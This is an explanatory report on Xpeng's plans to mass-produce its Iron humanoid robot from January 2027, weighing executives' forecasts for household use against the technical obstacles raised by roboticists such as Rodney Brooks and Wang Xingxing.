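# Xpeng's plan to mass-produce the Iron humanoid robot from January 2027 and bring it into homes

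## Xpeng, its Iron robot and the dates announced for it

Iron is a humanoid robot that walks on two legs and has two arms with hands. It is made by Xpeng, a Chinese company whose main business is electric cars. In late November 2026, two of Xpeng's leaders announced dates for the robot. He Xiaopeng, the chairman and chief executive, spoke on 25 November at AI Day, the company's technology event in Guangzhou. The car-industry news service Gasgoo (2026), in *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2*, reported that the roadmap has "hardware mass production" starting in January 2027, trial work in Xpeng's Chinese stores in the first quarter, and an official launch in the second.

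Brian Gu gave the other date, saying Iron would reach homes in "one to two years", according to Poultney (2026) in *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*, a TechRadar report of 27 November. Counted from that week, that means between late November 2027 and late November 2028. A day later, the news site bdnews24 (2026) went slightly further, with a Bengali headline that robots would handle the housework within two years. Home use means only that a robot operates in a private household rather than a shop, museum, office or factory, regardless of how much housework it can do.

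He Xiaopeng was more cautious about homes, saying at the AI Day that broader household adoption could come around 2029 or later, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). Both men could be right if Gu meant the first few homes and He Xiaopeng meant many. CNA's *China’s Xpeng targets overseas robotaxi trials next year* (2026) lists Gu as vice-chairman and president, but Poultney lists him as co-president.

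Xpeng, which celebrated its twelfth anniversary on 5 December 2026, is based in Guangzhou and listed in New York and Hong Kong. It released its first car, the G3, about eight years ago. It now describes itself as a "Physical AI" company (XPENG, 2026), meaning AI that controls machines in the real world: cars, driverless taxis, flying vehicles and robots. XPENG's Swiss press office says the company has spent eight years on robotics research and built eight generations of prototypes, including four-legged machines. The robotics unit, Dogotix, has its own investors, who put in about $900 million in August 2026.

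### The robot

The version that Xpeng plans to build from January is 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg. It has 76 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. A hinge joint like the elbow counts as one, and a ball joint like the shoulder counts as three. Gasgoo's breakdown gives each hand 21, the neck three, and the hips and waist nine, which leaves 22 for the rest of the arms and legs. More than half are therefore in the hands. Space is also tightest there, because Xpeng builds the hands at human size and has to find room for the actuators, the sets of motor, gearing and sensors that drive the joints. He Xiaopeng admitted on stage that the hands' abilities are still at an early stage.

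Iron's body has more than 1,500 tactile sensing points, which detect contact and pressure. Xpeng puts their coverage at "more than 80%". Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026) explains that this percentage refers to key areas such as the hands, arms, hips, legs and feet, not the whole skin.

Iron has three Turing chips, the AI processor Xpeng designed for its cars, which together perform 2,250 trillion operations per second (TOPS). The robot does most of its computing on board and relies little on a distant data centre, so it can still navigate when the connection drops. Xpeng calls this "strong edge, weak cloud". The software includes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. A related model handles conversation, and Xpeng says it speaks over a dozen languages.

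Iron runs on a solid-state battery, which uses a solid material where an ordinary lithium battery uses a liquid. Twenty minutes of charging gives an hour and a half of operation, and the robot can charge itself standing or sitting. He Xiaopeng presented this as 24/7 availability. On those figures, a single robot that only worked and charged would work nine hours out of every eleven, which is good but not continuous. Iron tolerates splashes but not rain. All of these specifications come from the company, and Modern Robotics & A.I. had seen no independent testing of them.

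The Iron that Xpeng first showed in November 2024 was 178 cm tall and weighed 70 kg, according to EVMagz. The production model is eight centimetres shorter and eight kilograms lighter. An Xpeng release, AAP's *XPENG Unveils AI Tech Tree Strategy Upgrade to Reshape Future Mobility*, listed 60 joints and 200 degrees of freedom for the first Iron. Those 200 degrees of freedom must have been counted differently from today's 76, because even 60 ball joints would allow only 180 rotations. The drop from 200 to 76 therefore shouldn't be read as a loss of ability.

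The production model is more closely based on the November 2025 redesign, which introduced the human-like spine, the artificial muscles under a soft skin, the curved display in the head, the three Turing chips and the solid-state battery. That version walked so smoothly that viewers suspected there was a person inside, and Xpeng had to cut the skin open to show otherwise. It had 82 degrees of freedom, 22 of them in each hand, according to Open Magazine's *XPENG’s IRON Comes Alive*. The production model has six fewer, one from each hand and four from the rest of the body, but the same chips and computing power. Having fewer driven joints leaves fewer parts to assemble and fewer to break, which would suit mass production, though this is an inference from the numbers and not a reason Xpeng gave. In the intervening year, the company shifted its effort from walking to the skills that a job requires,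 according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch in Second Half of Next Year* (2026). Xpeng reports having collected training data in more than 250 scenarios and 15 kinds of job.

### From "end of 2026" to January 2027

The production date goes back to the AI Day of 5 November 2025, when He Xiaopeng said that large-scale production of Iron would begin by the end of 2026. Xpeng presented Iron alongside a driving model, a driverless taxi and flying vehicles, and CGTN's *Chinese EV maker XPENG unveils Next-Gen IRON humanoid* (2025) reported that the company intended to mass-produce all four. Monika's *XPENG unveils next-generation humanoid robot IRON* listed museums, car showrooms and shopping centres, but not homes, as destinations for the first robots, along with inspection trials at the steelmaker Baosteel.

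In May 2026 Xpeng gathered nearly 1,000 employees for what it called a mobilisation meeting. He Xiaopeng repeated the year-end target there and added that robots would be working as sales assistants in Xpeng's stores in the first quarter of 2027. Two weeks later he took over the robot unit himself. Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng Issues Internal Memo* (2026) describes a memo in which he announced a final 200-day sprint to mass production and compared the unit's position to the car business's just before the G3. Two hundred days from 10 June is 27 December, which left almost no slack before the year-end target. *From cars to humanoids* (Chen, 2026) reports that He Xiaopeng had already been spending at least one full day a week on robots for a year, so his takeover of the unit was perhaps less abrupt than it looked.

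On 8 September Xpeng opened its robot production line, and the first Iron to complete automated assembly walked off it. Mass production was then due by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). The timetable that He Xiaopeng showed in Paris on 12 October, summarised in TechNode's *XPENG plans humanoid robot deliveries in 2027 and European rollout* (2026), had the same target. On 16 November, He Xiaopeng told investors on an earnings call that production would start on 1 January 2027.

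Xpeng held its 2026 AI Day nine days later, the eighth according to Motorionline's *XPENG svela Turing Physical AI e il robot IRON* (2026). It presented a common AI design for its cars, taxis and robots, and announced the YOYO-01, its first purpose-built driverless taxi. Seven Irons appeared. One walked on stage, gave a speech in Chinese and English, chatted with He Xiaopeng and walked back to its charging spot. Xpeng said nobody was controlling the robot remotely, but outsiders could not check this. At the Guangzhou Auto Show on 27 November, eight Irons received visitors and explained the cars, and Xpeng added a worldwide rollout to the roadmap. The company repeated the whole plan at its anniversary party in December, which the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家) covered in *小鹏：预计 2027 年 1 月高阶通用人形机器人进入硬件量产阶段* (2026).

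| Date of statement | Occasion | Start of mass production | Later steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | AI Day | End of 2026 | Museums, showrooms and shopping centres first | Monika |
| May 2026 | Staff meeting | End of 2026 | Xpeng stores in the first quarter of 2027 | Gasgoo |
| 10 June 2026 | He Xiaopeng's memo | After a 200-day sprint | None given | Gasgoo |
| 8 September 2026 | First robot off the line | End of 2026 | Sales and deliveries in China and abroad by 2027 | Xinhua |
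| 12 October 2026 | Paris event | End of 2026 | Deliveries in the first half of 2027, promotion in Europe in the second | TechNode |
| 16 November 2026 | Earnings call | 1 January 2027 | None reported | Modern Robotics & A.I. |
| 25 November 2026 | AI Day | January 2027 ("hardware") | Xpeng stores in the first quarter, launch in the second | Gasgoo |
| 27 November 2026 | Guangzhou Auto Show | January 2027 ("hardware") | As above, plus worldwide rollout in the second half | Gasgoo |
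| 5 December 2026 | Twelfth anniversary | January 2027 ("hardware") | As above | IT之家 |

Xpeng had held its production target for a year, and it has slipped by only a day to a month. "By the end of 2026" meant 31 December at the latest. Xpeng gave 1 January 2027 on its earnings call, and "January" could mean as late as the 31st. The date for the stores has not changed since May.

Changes to the delivery date are harder to judge. The timetable given in Paris had deliveries starting in the first half of 2027. By early December, less than two months later, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that global deliveries would start in the second half, which appears to be a six-month delay. The actual delay may be smaller, because the later date is for the world market. A robot delivered to a Chinese shopping mall in June would meet the Paris timetable without affecting the global date.

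Xpeng also changed its wording, which matters more than a difference of a few weeks. Until October it promised mass production, but in November this became *hardware* mass production.

### What each date refers to

Mass production means repeatedly manufacturing a fixed design on a production line, so a few dozen robots would qualify. Xpeng gave no production volume when it announced the January date, but *Race against Tesla* (Ren, 2026) reported He Xiaopeng's July projection of a million robots sold by 2030.

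The January plan covers only the robot's hardware. Xpeng intends to add the skills that would make it useful later, by software update. He Xiaopeng said Iron "certainly won't be a perfect employee" and for now suits stable, repetitive tasks. *小鹏机器人将于2027年1月正式量产* (2026), 东方财富网's report of the AI Day, gives a reason for building the bodies before the skills are ready. Robots at work produce data that improve the AI models, and better models make the robots more useful. Xpeng cannot start that loop with a handful of prototypes. Whether it meets the January date will therefore be evidence about its ability to manufacture, but will show little about what Iron can do.

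One robot came off a new Xpeng line on 8 September, and some coverage described mass production as already under way, well before January 2027. Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026) described a move from research "to full-scale manufacturing". CleanTechnica (2026) wrote that the first robot "isn't just a pre-production prototype", and ten days later Jin (2026), in *XPeng признала*, told Russian readers of a move to series production. Xpeng's own statements were more careful. Its release, XPENG's *IRON, the World's First Advanced General-Purpose Humanoid Robot* (2026), referred to commissioning the lines, and its Swiss office wrote that the factory "creates the conditions for mass production". As late as 25 November, He Xiaopeng was still reporting that the first unit had passed production validation, which checks that a line can build the design as intended.

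The trial in the stores, which Xpeng calls an internship, involves no sale either. Xpeng will own the robots, the shops and the cars that the robots describe, so it can start the trial on time with machines that no outside customer would yet accept and send a technician whenever one stops working.

English reports use different terms for what Xpeng plans in the second quarter. Gasgoo calls it an "official launch" in one article and a "commercial launch" in another, TechNode an "external launch", and Modern Robotics & A.I. a "public release". The Chinese wording suggests that Iron will go on sale later, though the English terms could lead readers to expect sales in April. *小鹏人形机器人IRON将于明年1月进入硬件量产* (2026), a short notice from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) that cites Xpeng directly, says the company is aiming for *duiwai fabu* in the second quarter, a formal release or unveiling to the outside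 world. IT之家, also citing the company, uses the same phrase for the second quarter but *quanqiu shangshi* for the second half of the year. *Shangshi* means going on the market. Chinese carmakers routinely unveil a model at one event and put it on sale at another, sometimes months later.

Xpeng's wording puts the official launch in the second quarter of 2027 and the start of outside sales in the second half. Xpeng has promised price details at the launch, so it could start taking orders from business customers that day. The word *quanqiu* ("worldwide") also leaves room for a few early sales inside China. Neither would make the second quarter a general sales date, and deliveries would come later than orders in any case.

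The move into homes has to follow all this, within Gu's window. If Iron goes on the market in July 2027, Xpeng will have more than four months between the first outside sales and the opening of that window in late November. If it goes on the market in December, the window will already be open, and Xpeng will have to do most of the work of getting Iron into homes in the second of Gu's two years.

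## The case for Iron in homes within one to two years

Brian Gu made his "one to two years" forecast in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC. *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported the forecast without any conditions.

In bdnews24's Bengali report, Gu says that after successful use in commercial settings, it might take another one to two years before Xpeng can start thinking about sending robots into homes. The exact wording is uncertain because the quotation has been translated from English into Bengali and back. The condition that commercial use must succeed first seems to be reported accurately, because TecStudio's *XPENG prevê robôs humanoides fazendo tarefas domésticas em até dois anos* (2026), a Brazilian article that draws on the same interview at third hand, also makes home versions depend on how the robots do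 in Xpeng's showrooms.

### When the one to two years would start

The condition affects the dates. Gu did not define success in commercial settings, so the last two rows below are illustrations.

| Counting from | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| The interview, late November 2026 | Late November 2027 | Late November 2028 |
| Start of hardware mass production, January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
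| Success after one quarter in Xpeng's stores, end of March 2027 | End of March 2028 | End of March 2029 |
| Success after the first sales to outside businesses, end of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |

If the one to two years are counted from the end of 2027, the slowest of these counts, Gu hardly disagrees with He Xiaopeng, who expected broader household adoption around 2029 or later. Gu's outlook would also have changed less than the headlines suggest. In March 2025, Xpeng thought household humanoids might take half a decade, or until early 2030, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xpeng says robotics industry will get bigger than automotive sector*. The new forecast is only three to 15 months earlier than that if counted from the end of 2027, compared with 16 to 28 months if counted from the interview.

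The faster timelines have some support. eWeek's *XPENG CEO Leads Humanoid Robot Push as Mass Production Nears* (2026) described a June 2026 roadmap that set 2028 as the target for household deployments. Xpeng probably hopes to have its first robots in homes that year, but Gu's wording leaves room to wait if the shop deployments go badly.

### What Gu promised

In Kitson's account, Gu mentions only "household chores" and gives no examples. TecStudio names laundry and dishes, but as part of a forecast by Xpeng, not a quotation from Gu. It took the forecast from the technology site Android Headlines, so the examples may not be Gu's.

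Xpeng has been more specific elsewhere, though without dates. At the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in September 2026, its representatives told Live Science that the robots would "one day" clean and fold laundry. They compared humanoid robots to the smartphones of the mid-2000s and expected them to spread on a similar scale over the next few years. Humanoid.guide's *Xpeng bets on Iron humanoid robot as it widens AI strategy* describes laundry, cooking and meal preparation as He Xiaopeng's long-term goal. Simple, repetitive jobs would come first, and he considered household cleaning and caregiving much harder.

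Companionship has come up mainly in connection with Iron's appearance. In November 2025, Xpeng said the robot's synthetic skin should make it feel "warmer and more intimate", according to BGR's *Xpeng Debuts Humanoid Robot With Synthetic Skin*. The article also noted that Xpeng was not targeting daily chores at the time. A robot that mostly talked and kept someone company would be much easier to deliver than one that did the washing, and it would still count as home use.

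Gu also wants Xpeng to sell tens of thousands of robots in 2027, Kitson reports. Taken literally, that means at least 20,000, or nearly 1,700 a month from January. The June roadmap was slower, with output of just over 1,000 a month, eventually rising to about 50,000 a year.

Very few of these robots would go to households. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that about 98% of planned production is for commercial partners. If that share applied to 20,000 robots, 400 would be left for consumers, and at 50,000 there would be 1,000. A few hundred customers could therefore be enough for Gu to be right about homes. He also expects the business as a whole to grow gradually. In an April 2026 Reuters interview carried by Malay Mail (2026), he expected robots to outgrow Xpeng's car business within 10 to 20 years.

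In the published accounts of the CNBC interview, Gu did not say how many households would get Iron or which country would come first. The October timetable that TechNode reported also included no starting location for home use.

Gu also didn't give a success rate, which matters for chores because they have many steps. Suppose a load of laundry takes 20 actions and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single mistake spoils the job, it will finish about 82% of loads. At 95% per action, it will finish only about 36%.

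Gu also did not promise that Iron would work without a person controlling it remotely, either all the time or when it gets stuck. Xpeng denied that anyone was controlling Iron at the AI Day, but that denial covered only the demonstration. Iron could still reach homes on time even if it needed an operator for every unfamiliar object.

### The argument for the timeline

Xpeng has not set out its reasoning in one place. Gu's and He Xiaopeng's remarks can be put together as follows:

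1. A carmaker can build the robot's body in large numbers.
2. Robots working in shops gather experience that prototypes in a laboratory cannot.
3. Software updates turn that experience into new skills for every robot.
4. A human-like body can learn from human behaviour and fits rooms made for people.
5. The cost of a robot falls towards that of a car.
6. Robots that have succeeded in shops can therefore move into homes one to two years later.

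Xpeng has good reasons to be confident about the body. When He Xiaopeng took over the robot unit in June 2026, he wanted to apply the car business's experience in manufacturing, supply chains and foreign expansion to Iron, according to Yicai Global's *Xpeng Founder Steps In to Steer Robotics Business*. He Xiaopeng has long regarded cars as a type of robot, and the two products share an AI design that extends to control systems and hardware, according to Monika (2026) in *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots*. Gu told CNBC that US limits on access to Nvidia's advanced equipment had not held back the robot because Xpeng had already learned to design its own chips for driver assistance. Xpeng can also spread much of the cost of all this over its cars, while a start-up would have to pay for it from robot sales.

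Gu has consistently said the robots will start in businesses. In March 2025 he said they would go first to factories and retail outlets, and by April 2026 he was talking about reception and sales. In October he told CNA that Iron would work in Xpeng's own stores before the company offered it to outside customers.

Working in shops also gives the robot practice at what Gu considers the hardest problem. TecStudio reports that he told CNBC the hardest part was getting the robot to walk, talk and use its hands at the same time without falling over or losing focus. A prototype can rehearse a route and a speech, but a robot in a shop has to cope with interruptions, such as a child running past while it is answering a question, and a home robot will have to do the same.

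Robots working in shops would also ease a shortage of training data. Chatbots could learn from a vast supply of existing text, but no comparable record exists of how a robot's joints should move or how hard its fingers should press. Xpeng acknowledged a training-data problem in November 2025 and set up a data factory in Guangzhou, according to CGTN (2025). A thousand robots in shops, each working eight hours a day, would produce 8,000 hours of experience daily, as much as one robot running non-stop for about eleven months.

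Xpeng could then use software updates to copy a skill, such as folding a shirt, to every Iron with the same hardware. This is probably the best reason to think that progress could be fast after a slow start. In May 2026 He Xiaopeng stressed the value of the robots' software and said that they could scale up far faster than cars after a breakthrough in their abilities, according to Internet Info Agency's *XPeng Plans to Mass-Produce Humanoid Robots by End of 2026* (2026). He did not say when that breakthrough would come.

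He Xiaopeng gave three reasons for the human-like body in an interview that KrASIA published as *Xpeng’s next chapter lies in physical AI, says CEO He Xiaopeng*. The first is that the best training data come from the human world. A recording of someone loading a dishwasher shows where the hands go and in what order, and a robot with similar arms and fingers can imitate it more directly than one with a single gripper. The robot still has to learn by touch how tightly to hold each plate, because the recording doesn't show that.

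His second reason is that homes and factories are built for humans. Stairs, door handles and high cupboards all suit a body of roughly human size, and designing a robot to fit the house is cheaper than altering the house. This is a good argument for arms and hands, but a weaker one for legs in a flat without stairs, where a robot on wheels could reach most of the same things and would be less likely to fall.

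The third reason is that people relate emotionally to humanoid robots. This may help Xpeng sell Iron, but it doesn't affect whether Iron can do the washing.

He Xiaopeng believes that a humanoid will eventually cost about as much to make as a car, according to eWeek's *XPENG Cuts Open IRON Robot on Stage*. His prediction has no date, but the one-to-two-year timeline doesn't depend on it, since a few hundred early buyers could pay far more than an ordinary family would.

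Building the body and lowering its cost are manufacturing problems. Xpeng can plan for them with suppliers, machines and shifts, and its record with cars is relevant evidence. Putting robots in its own shops is an organisational task that Xpeng also controls. Turning experience into reliable new skills and learning from recordings of people are research problems. More money and staff may speed up the research, but they cannot guarantee a result by a certain quarter.

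### Whether shop skills carry over to homes

The conclusion could be false even if all five supporting claims are true. Xpeng might build 20,000 robots, put them to work in showrooms, improve them every month and halve their cost, and still have a robot that is an excellent shop assistant but cannot clear a dinner table. The conclusion also depends on skills learned in shops carrying over to homes, which is also a question for research.

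Some of the skills Iron uses at work should carry over to homes. Walking among people, keeping balance, understanding speech and finding the charger are much the same in both places. Months of daily work would also show which joints wear out and how often the robot falls, which Xpeng would want to know before putting a 62 kg machine in a home.

Household chores depend mostly on the hands, the most complicated part of the robot. A showroom guide uses its hands little, because it can do most of its job by walking, talking and pointing. Ten thousand hours of explaining cars would therefore teach it very little about handling wet plates or changing a duvet cover.

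Homes also differ from Xpeng's showrooms, which have level floors and a limited range of cars, and which the company can map in advance. Every home has its own layout, and clutter that moves from day to day.

Shops also have staff who can step in when a robot needs help, whereas the only person around in a home may be the customer. Pandaily's *XPeng CEO He Xiaopeng Shares Vision for Humanoid Robots* applies the car industry's scale for self-driving to robots. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch constantly. At Level 3 it drives itself in some conditions and the driver takes over when asked, and at Level 4 it doesn't need the driver to take over within its set conditions. He Xiaopeng put the humanoid robots of the time at Level 2, made Level 3 the goal for Iron, and said general-purpose humanoids would need Level 4 before they could truly enter households. By that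 standard, Iron could reach its goal and do well in shops but still not be ready for homes. In November 2025, He Xiaopeng estimated that it would take five to ten years for robots to be safe and useful in homes at scale (Electrek, 2025).

Wang Xingxing, who heads the rival Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects the industry's "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He means the point when a robot can handle about 80% of tasks in a place or home that is new to it. Wang was speaking in August 2026, so his fastest case runs from August 2028 to August 2029. Only about the first three months of that period fall within Gu's window, if the window is counted from the interview. Wang had little reason to be pessimistic, as Unitree's shares had just soared on their stock-market debut.

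Gu's forecast does not require anything so general, though. A household robot stays in one home, where it can learn the rooms over several weeks, and its owner might be content with three or four chores. Xpeng could also teach those chores in its data factory instead of waiting for the robot to pick them up from shop work. The shops would then mainly test whether the robot was reliable.

Xpeng could make the store trial more informative by giving Iron manual tasks, such as clearing cups, wiping down the cars or putting brochures back. Success at those tasks would be much better evidence that Iron could be useful in homes than success at greeting visitors.

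## The case for shops first and homes later

Xpeng tried Iron in a factory before it settled on shops. For a year the robot tightened screws with a drill on one of the company's assembly lines, a job Xpeng had picked as the easiest human task to replace. Iron did the job worse than the employees, and high repair and replacement costs made it too expensive to use at scale, according to Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025).

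He Xiaopeng described the trial at the November 2025 AI Day. He was reluctant to give dates for other uses, but when reporters pressed him he estimated three to five years for industry, alongside his estimate of five to ten for homes. That puts factory use between late 2028 and late 2030, and home use between late 2030 and late 2035. The screws probably contributed to his caution, because they are all alike and always in the same place, unlike almost everything in a kitchen.

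### Whether He Xiaopeng has changed his forecast

Three weeks before that AI Day, He Xiaopeng told a conference in Shanghai that humanoids would transform family life over the next 10 to 20 years, Deep News' *He Xiaopeng* (2025) reported. The two forecasts are compatible because transforming family life is a bigger change than being useful around the house.

He Xiaopeng's most specific timeline for homes is still five to ten years from November 2025. TechNode reported from the 2026 AI Day that he expected broader household adoption around 2029 or later. 2029 is at least a year before the earlier range begins, though "or later" leaves room for all of it. The headline of 东方财富网's *何小鹏：做机器人比做汽车难20倍* (2026) instead has advanced general-purpose robots entering "human life" more widely after 2029, and human life includes shops and museums. If both reports are of the same remark, he gave no new date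 for homes.

He Xiaopeng defines an advanced general-purpose robot as one that takes all its work instructions by voice, works around the clock and doesn't need many people to maintain and manage it. He thinks building one is 20 times harder than building a car.

He worries most about how many people a robot needs to look after it. IT之家 reported that he called himself extremely optimistic in the long term but cautious in the short term, because buyers will never recover the purchase price of a robot that can do only a few tasks and needs many people to look after it. Once the business model works, he expects unlimited demand, including from home services. Until then, he thinks a company should concentrate on doing one field well.

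Xpeng will start with guiding and selling. He Xiaopeng chose this work because the demand is clear and the setting is controlled, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. He thinks these jobs already make better economic sense than industrial ones, which will follow gradually, 孙 (2026) reported in *何小鹏：人形机器人定价将超30万元* for China's National Business Daily. Most humanoid makers start in factories instead. 凤凰网财经's *小鹏人形机器人定价将超30万元* (2026) says Xpeng is starting with service tasks because they are more structured and quicker to set up. They may well be quicker to set up, but hardly any work is more structured than an assembly line. A likelier reason is that a robot guide barely uses its hands, so it avoids most of the problems with the screws.

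He Xiaopeng's June 2026 memo described bringing robots into homes as Xpeng's vision, but it put guiding and shopping assistance first, followed by deeper retail work such as the job of cashier (孙, 2026, *兼任机器人业务CEO 何小鹏发布内部信*). On an August earnings call covered by 第一财经, he said that Iron's outside customers in 2027 would be in retail and services. 界面新闻's *对话何小鹏* (2026) describes the second-quarter launch as one for outside commercial customers, and neither it nor the 第一财经 report mentions households.

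### Whether he and Gu disagree

Gu's timetable looks much faster. Counted from his interview, it would put the first Irons in homes before He Xiaopeng expects humanoids to be ready for industry. The forecast was also unusual for Gu. A year earlier he had suggested that Tesla's valuation rested on announcements that might be premature, whereas Xpeng preferred to wait until it had the technology, Electrek reported.

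The two forecasts are still compatible if Gu meant only the first few hundred homes, which would be a fairly small commitment for Xpeng. It could choose the households, perhaps all in one city, and avoid those with stairs or small children. It would have to meet local safety rules and send help whenever a robot got stuck. To be useful at scale, Iron would have to work in homes Xpeng hadn't chosen, and mostly without help.

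The cost depends heavily on the amount of help. If each robot needs ten minutes of a person's time a day, 400 homes would need about 67 hours of help daily, or eight or nine people working eight-hour shifts. Xpeng could treat their wages as a research expense. A million homes would need more than 20,000 people, which is the kind of business He Xiaopeng says cannot work.

In *Beyond the CES hype* (2026), Jason Corso, a computer-vision specialist at the University of Michigan, argues that home robots need the "self-driving car playbook". Driverless taxis still have people who monitor them remotely and occasionally step in. If home robots follow the same path, the early ones will have remote helpers too.

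If Gu meant more than a pilot, and expected that by 2028 ordinary families could buy a robot that does the chores, the two men disagree, and He Xiaopeng's view probably deserves more weight because he runs the robot unit.

### Why a showroom is easier than a home

| | Xpeng showroom | Private home |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Changes rarely, and staff can keep the routes clear | Different in every home, with things left lying about |
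| Floor | Level and hard | Rugs, cables, thresholds and sometimes stairs |
| Main work | Walking, talking and pointing | Picking up, washing, folding and putting away |
| Objects to handle | Few, and the same every day | Hundreds, many of them soft, wet or breakable |
| When the robot gets stuck | A salesperson is a few steps away | The customer may be asleep or out |

A home's layout and floors are probably the smaller part of the problem. Iron can map a new place after one walk through it, according to Xpeng's account in Gasgoo. 智东西's *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！* (2026) reported from the AI Day that Iron can also recognise steps, plan its footsteps, and check itself for faults and try to stand up after a fall. If these claims hold outside Xpeng's buildings, Iron should be able to get around many homes.

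Handling objects is much harder than pointing at them because it requires more precision. A robot guide can be five centimetres off when it points at a headlight and still be understood, but a robot reaching for a wine glass may knock it over if it misses by that much.

Small failures are also more serious in a home, where there are no staff to fix them. One reader of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's blog keeps a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, in a home shared by two people aged 72 and 62, and has to rescue it almost weekly. In a showroom, each rescue would take a salesperson a minute. This is only one person's experience with a much simpler machine, but the TurtleBot also has an easier job, because it doesn't have to pick anything up.

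### Wang Xingxing's breakthrough

Wang Xingxing of Unitree put the "ChatGPT moment" two to ten years away. It would require a robot to do jobs it hasn't been taught, in a home it has never seen, from spoken or written instructions alone. Wang admitted in the same August speech that Unitree's robots still need retraining for every new task and are less efficient than human workers. Their movements can also go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters".

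Wang has also pushed back his forecast. At the same Beijing conference in 2025, he expected the breakthrough within five years, by August 2030 at the latest. His slowest case now ends in 2031 or even 2036, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*. He became less sure about when robots would be generally useful even though their acrobatics improved greatly over that year.

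Passing Wang's test would not make a robot a good housekeeper. If a family asked it to do ten things a day, it would still fail at about two of them.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects a longer wait. He considers the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February. He set out his reasons in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. Tesla and the American start-up Figure were training their robots on video of people doing tasks, which doesn't record what the fingers feel.

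Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, while Iron has just over 1,500 sensing points on its entire body.

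The usual argument that enough data will solve the problem rests on the success of speech recognition, image labelling and chatbots. Brooks thinks those successes depended on earlier inventions that captured the right signal. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras had been designed around human sight, and writing had already broken language into pieces. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording touch and playing it back, so developers don't know what to feed into the network.

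Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. The standard method trains a robot to go straight from its current sensor readings to its next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, or after September 2035.

Readers raised several objections under the essay, and Brooks answered some of them. The best objection is that video might be enough to teach robots to use their hands, just as text was enough to teach machines language. Sceptics had said that machines could never master language without experience of the things that words refer to, and Brooks admits that the new methods astonished him. But the reader who raised this objection also recognised that training data for dexterity is scarce.

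Another reader brought up Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. This is a good reply to companies that want to replace factory workers, but a weaker one for home robots, because a robot can do housework slowly. The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light her match, although she had a lifetime of practice with feeling in her hands, which a robot lacks.

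When a third reader suggested using other kinds of sensor, Brooks said he had nothing against that and was arguing only that ordinary cameras would not be enough by themselves. This narrows his claim considerably, and it applies only partly to Iron. Xpeng says the robot can feel pressure, friction and slipping and adjust its grip, 智东西 reported. But in early December He Xiaopeng named touch as the main remaining technical challenge, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. He Xiaopeng seems to agree with Brooks about the problem, but not about how long it will take to solve.

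Brooks has a stake in this debate because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over. He also enjoys contradicting people. Fernholz quotes him in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics* on finding an assumption everyone shares in order to "negate that thing". His account of touch is detailed and persuasive, but his figure of ten years is less well supported because it comes from a rule of thumb he calls his third law of robotics.

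Brooks also worries about legs. A full-size walking robot puts a lot of energy into its motors to keep its balance, and if it falls anyway, a leg can swing into someone with great force. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away. But He Xiaopeng promised in his June memo that the robot would be made for close contact with people, unlike machines that have to walk more than a metre away from them.

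A commenter who evidently works on Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work beside people in industry. Counted from the essay's publication, that would be September 2027, two months before Gu's window for homes opens. Brooks told the commenter not to expect it that soon.

Robots may be able to do some chores without a better sense of touch. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels and T-shirts needs only a simple pinch grip and precision of one to three centimetres. Hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out is much harder. A pilot household in 2028 could have a robot that folds towels, even if Brooks is right about dexterity in general.

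If the cashier's job in He Xiaopeng's memo included scanning and bagging, it would test Brooks's argument better than guiding visitors would, because the robot would have to pick up eggs, bottles and bags of rice without dropping or crushing them. If Iron were doing that at a profit by the end of 2029, Brooks would be wrong by more than five years, and useful home robots would seem much closer.

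## What Xpeng's car business and robot factory can produce

Xpeng delivered 118,390 cars between July and September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. That is nearly 1,300 cars a day, while its first target for Iron is just over 1,000 robots a month. Monika (2026), in *XPENG posts record Q3 revenue and vehicle deliveries*, reported revenue of 24.28 billion yuan for the quarter, up 19.1% on a year earlier. Xpeng expects to deliver 169,000 to 174,000 cars in the fourth quarter, according to 黄 (2026), in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*.

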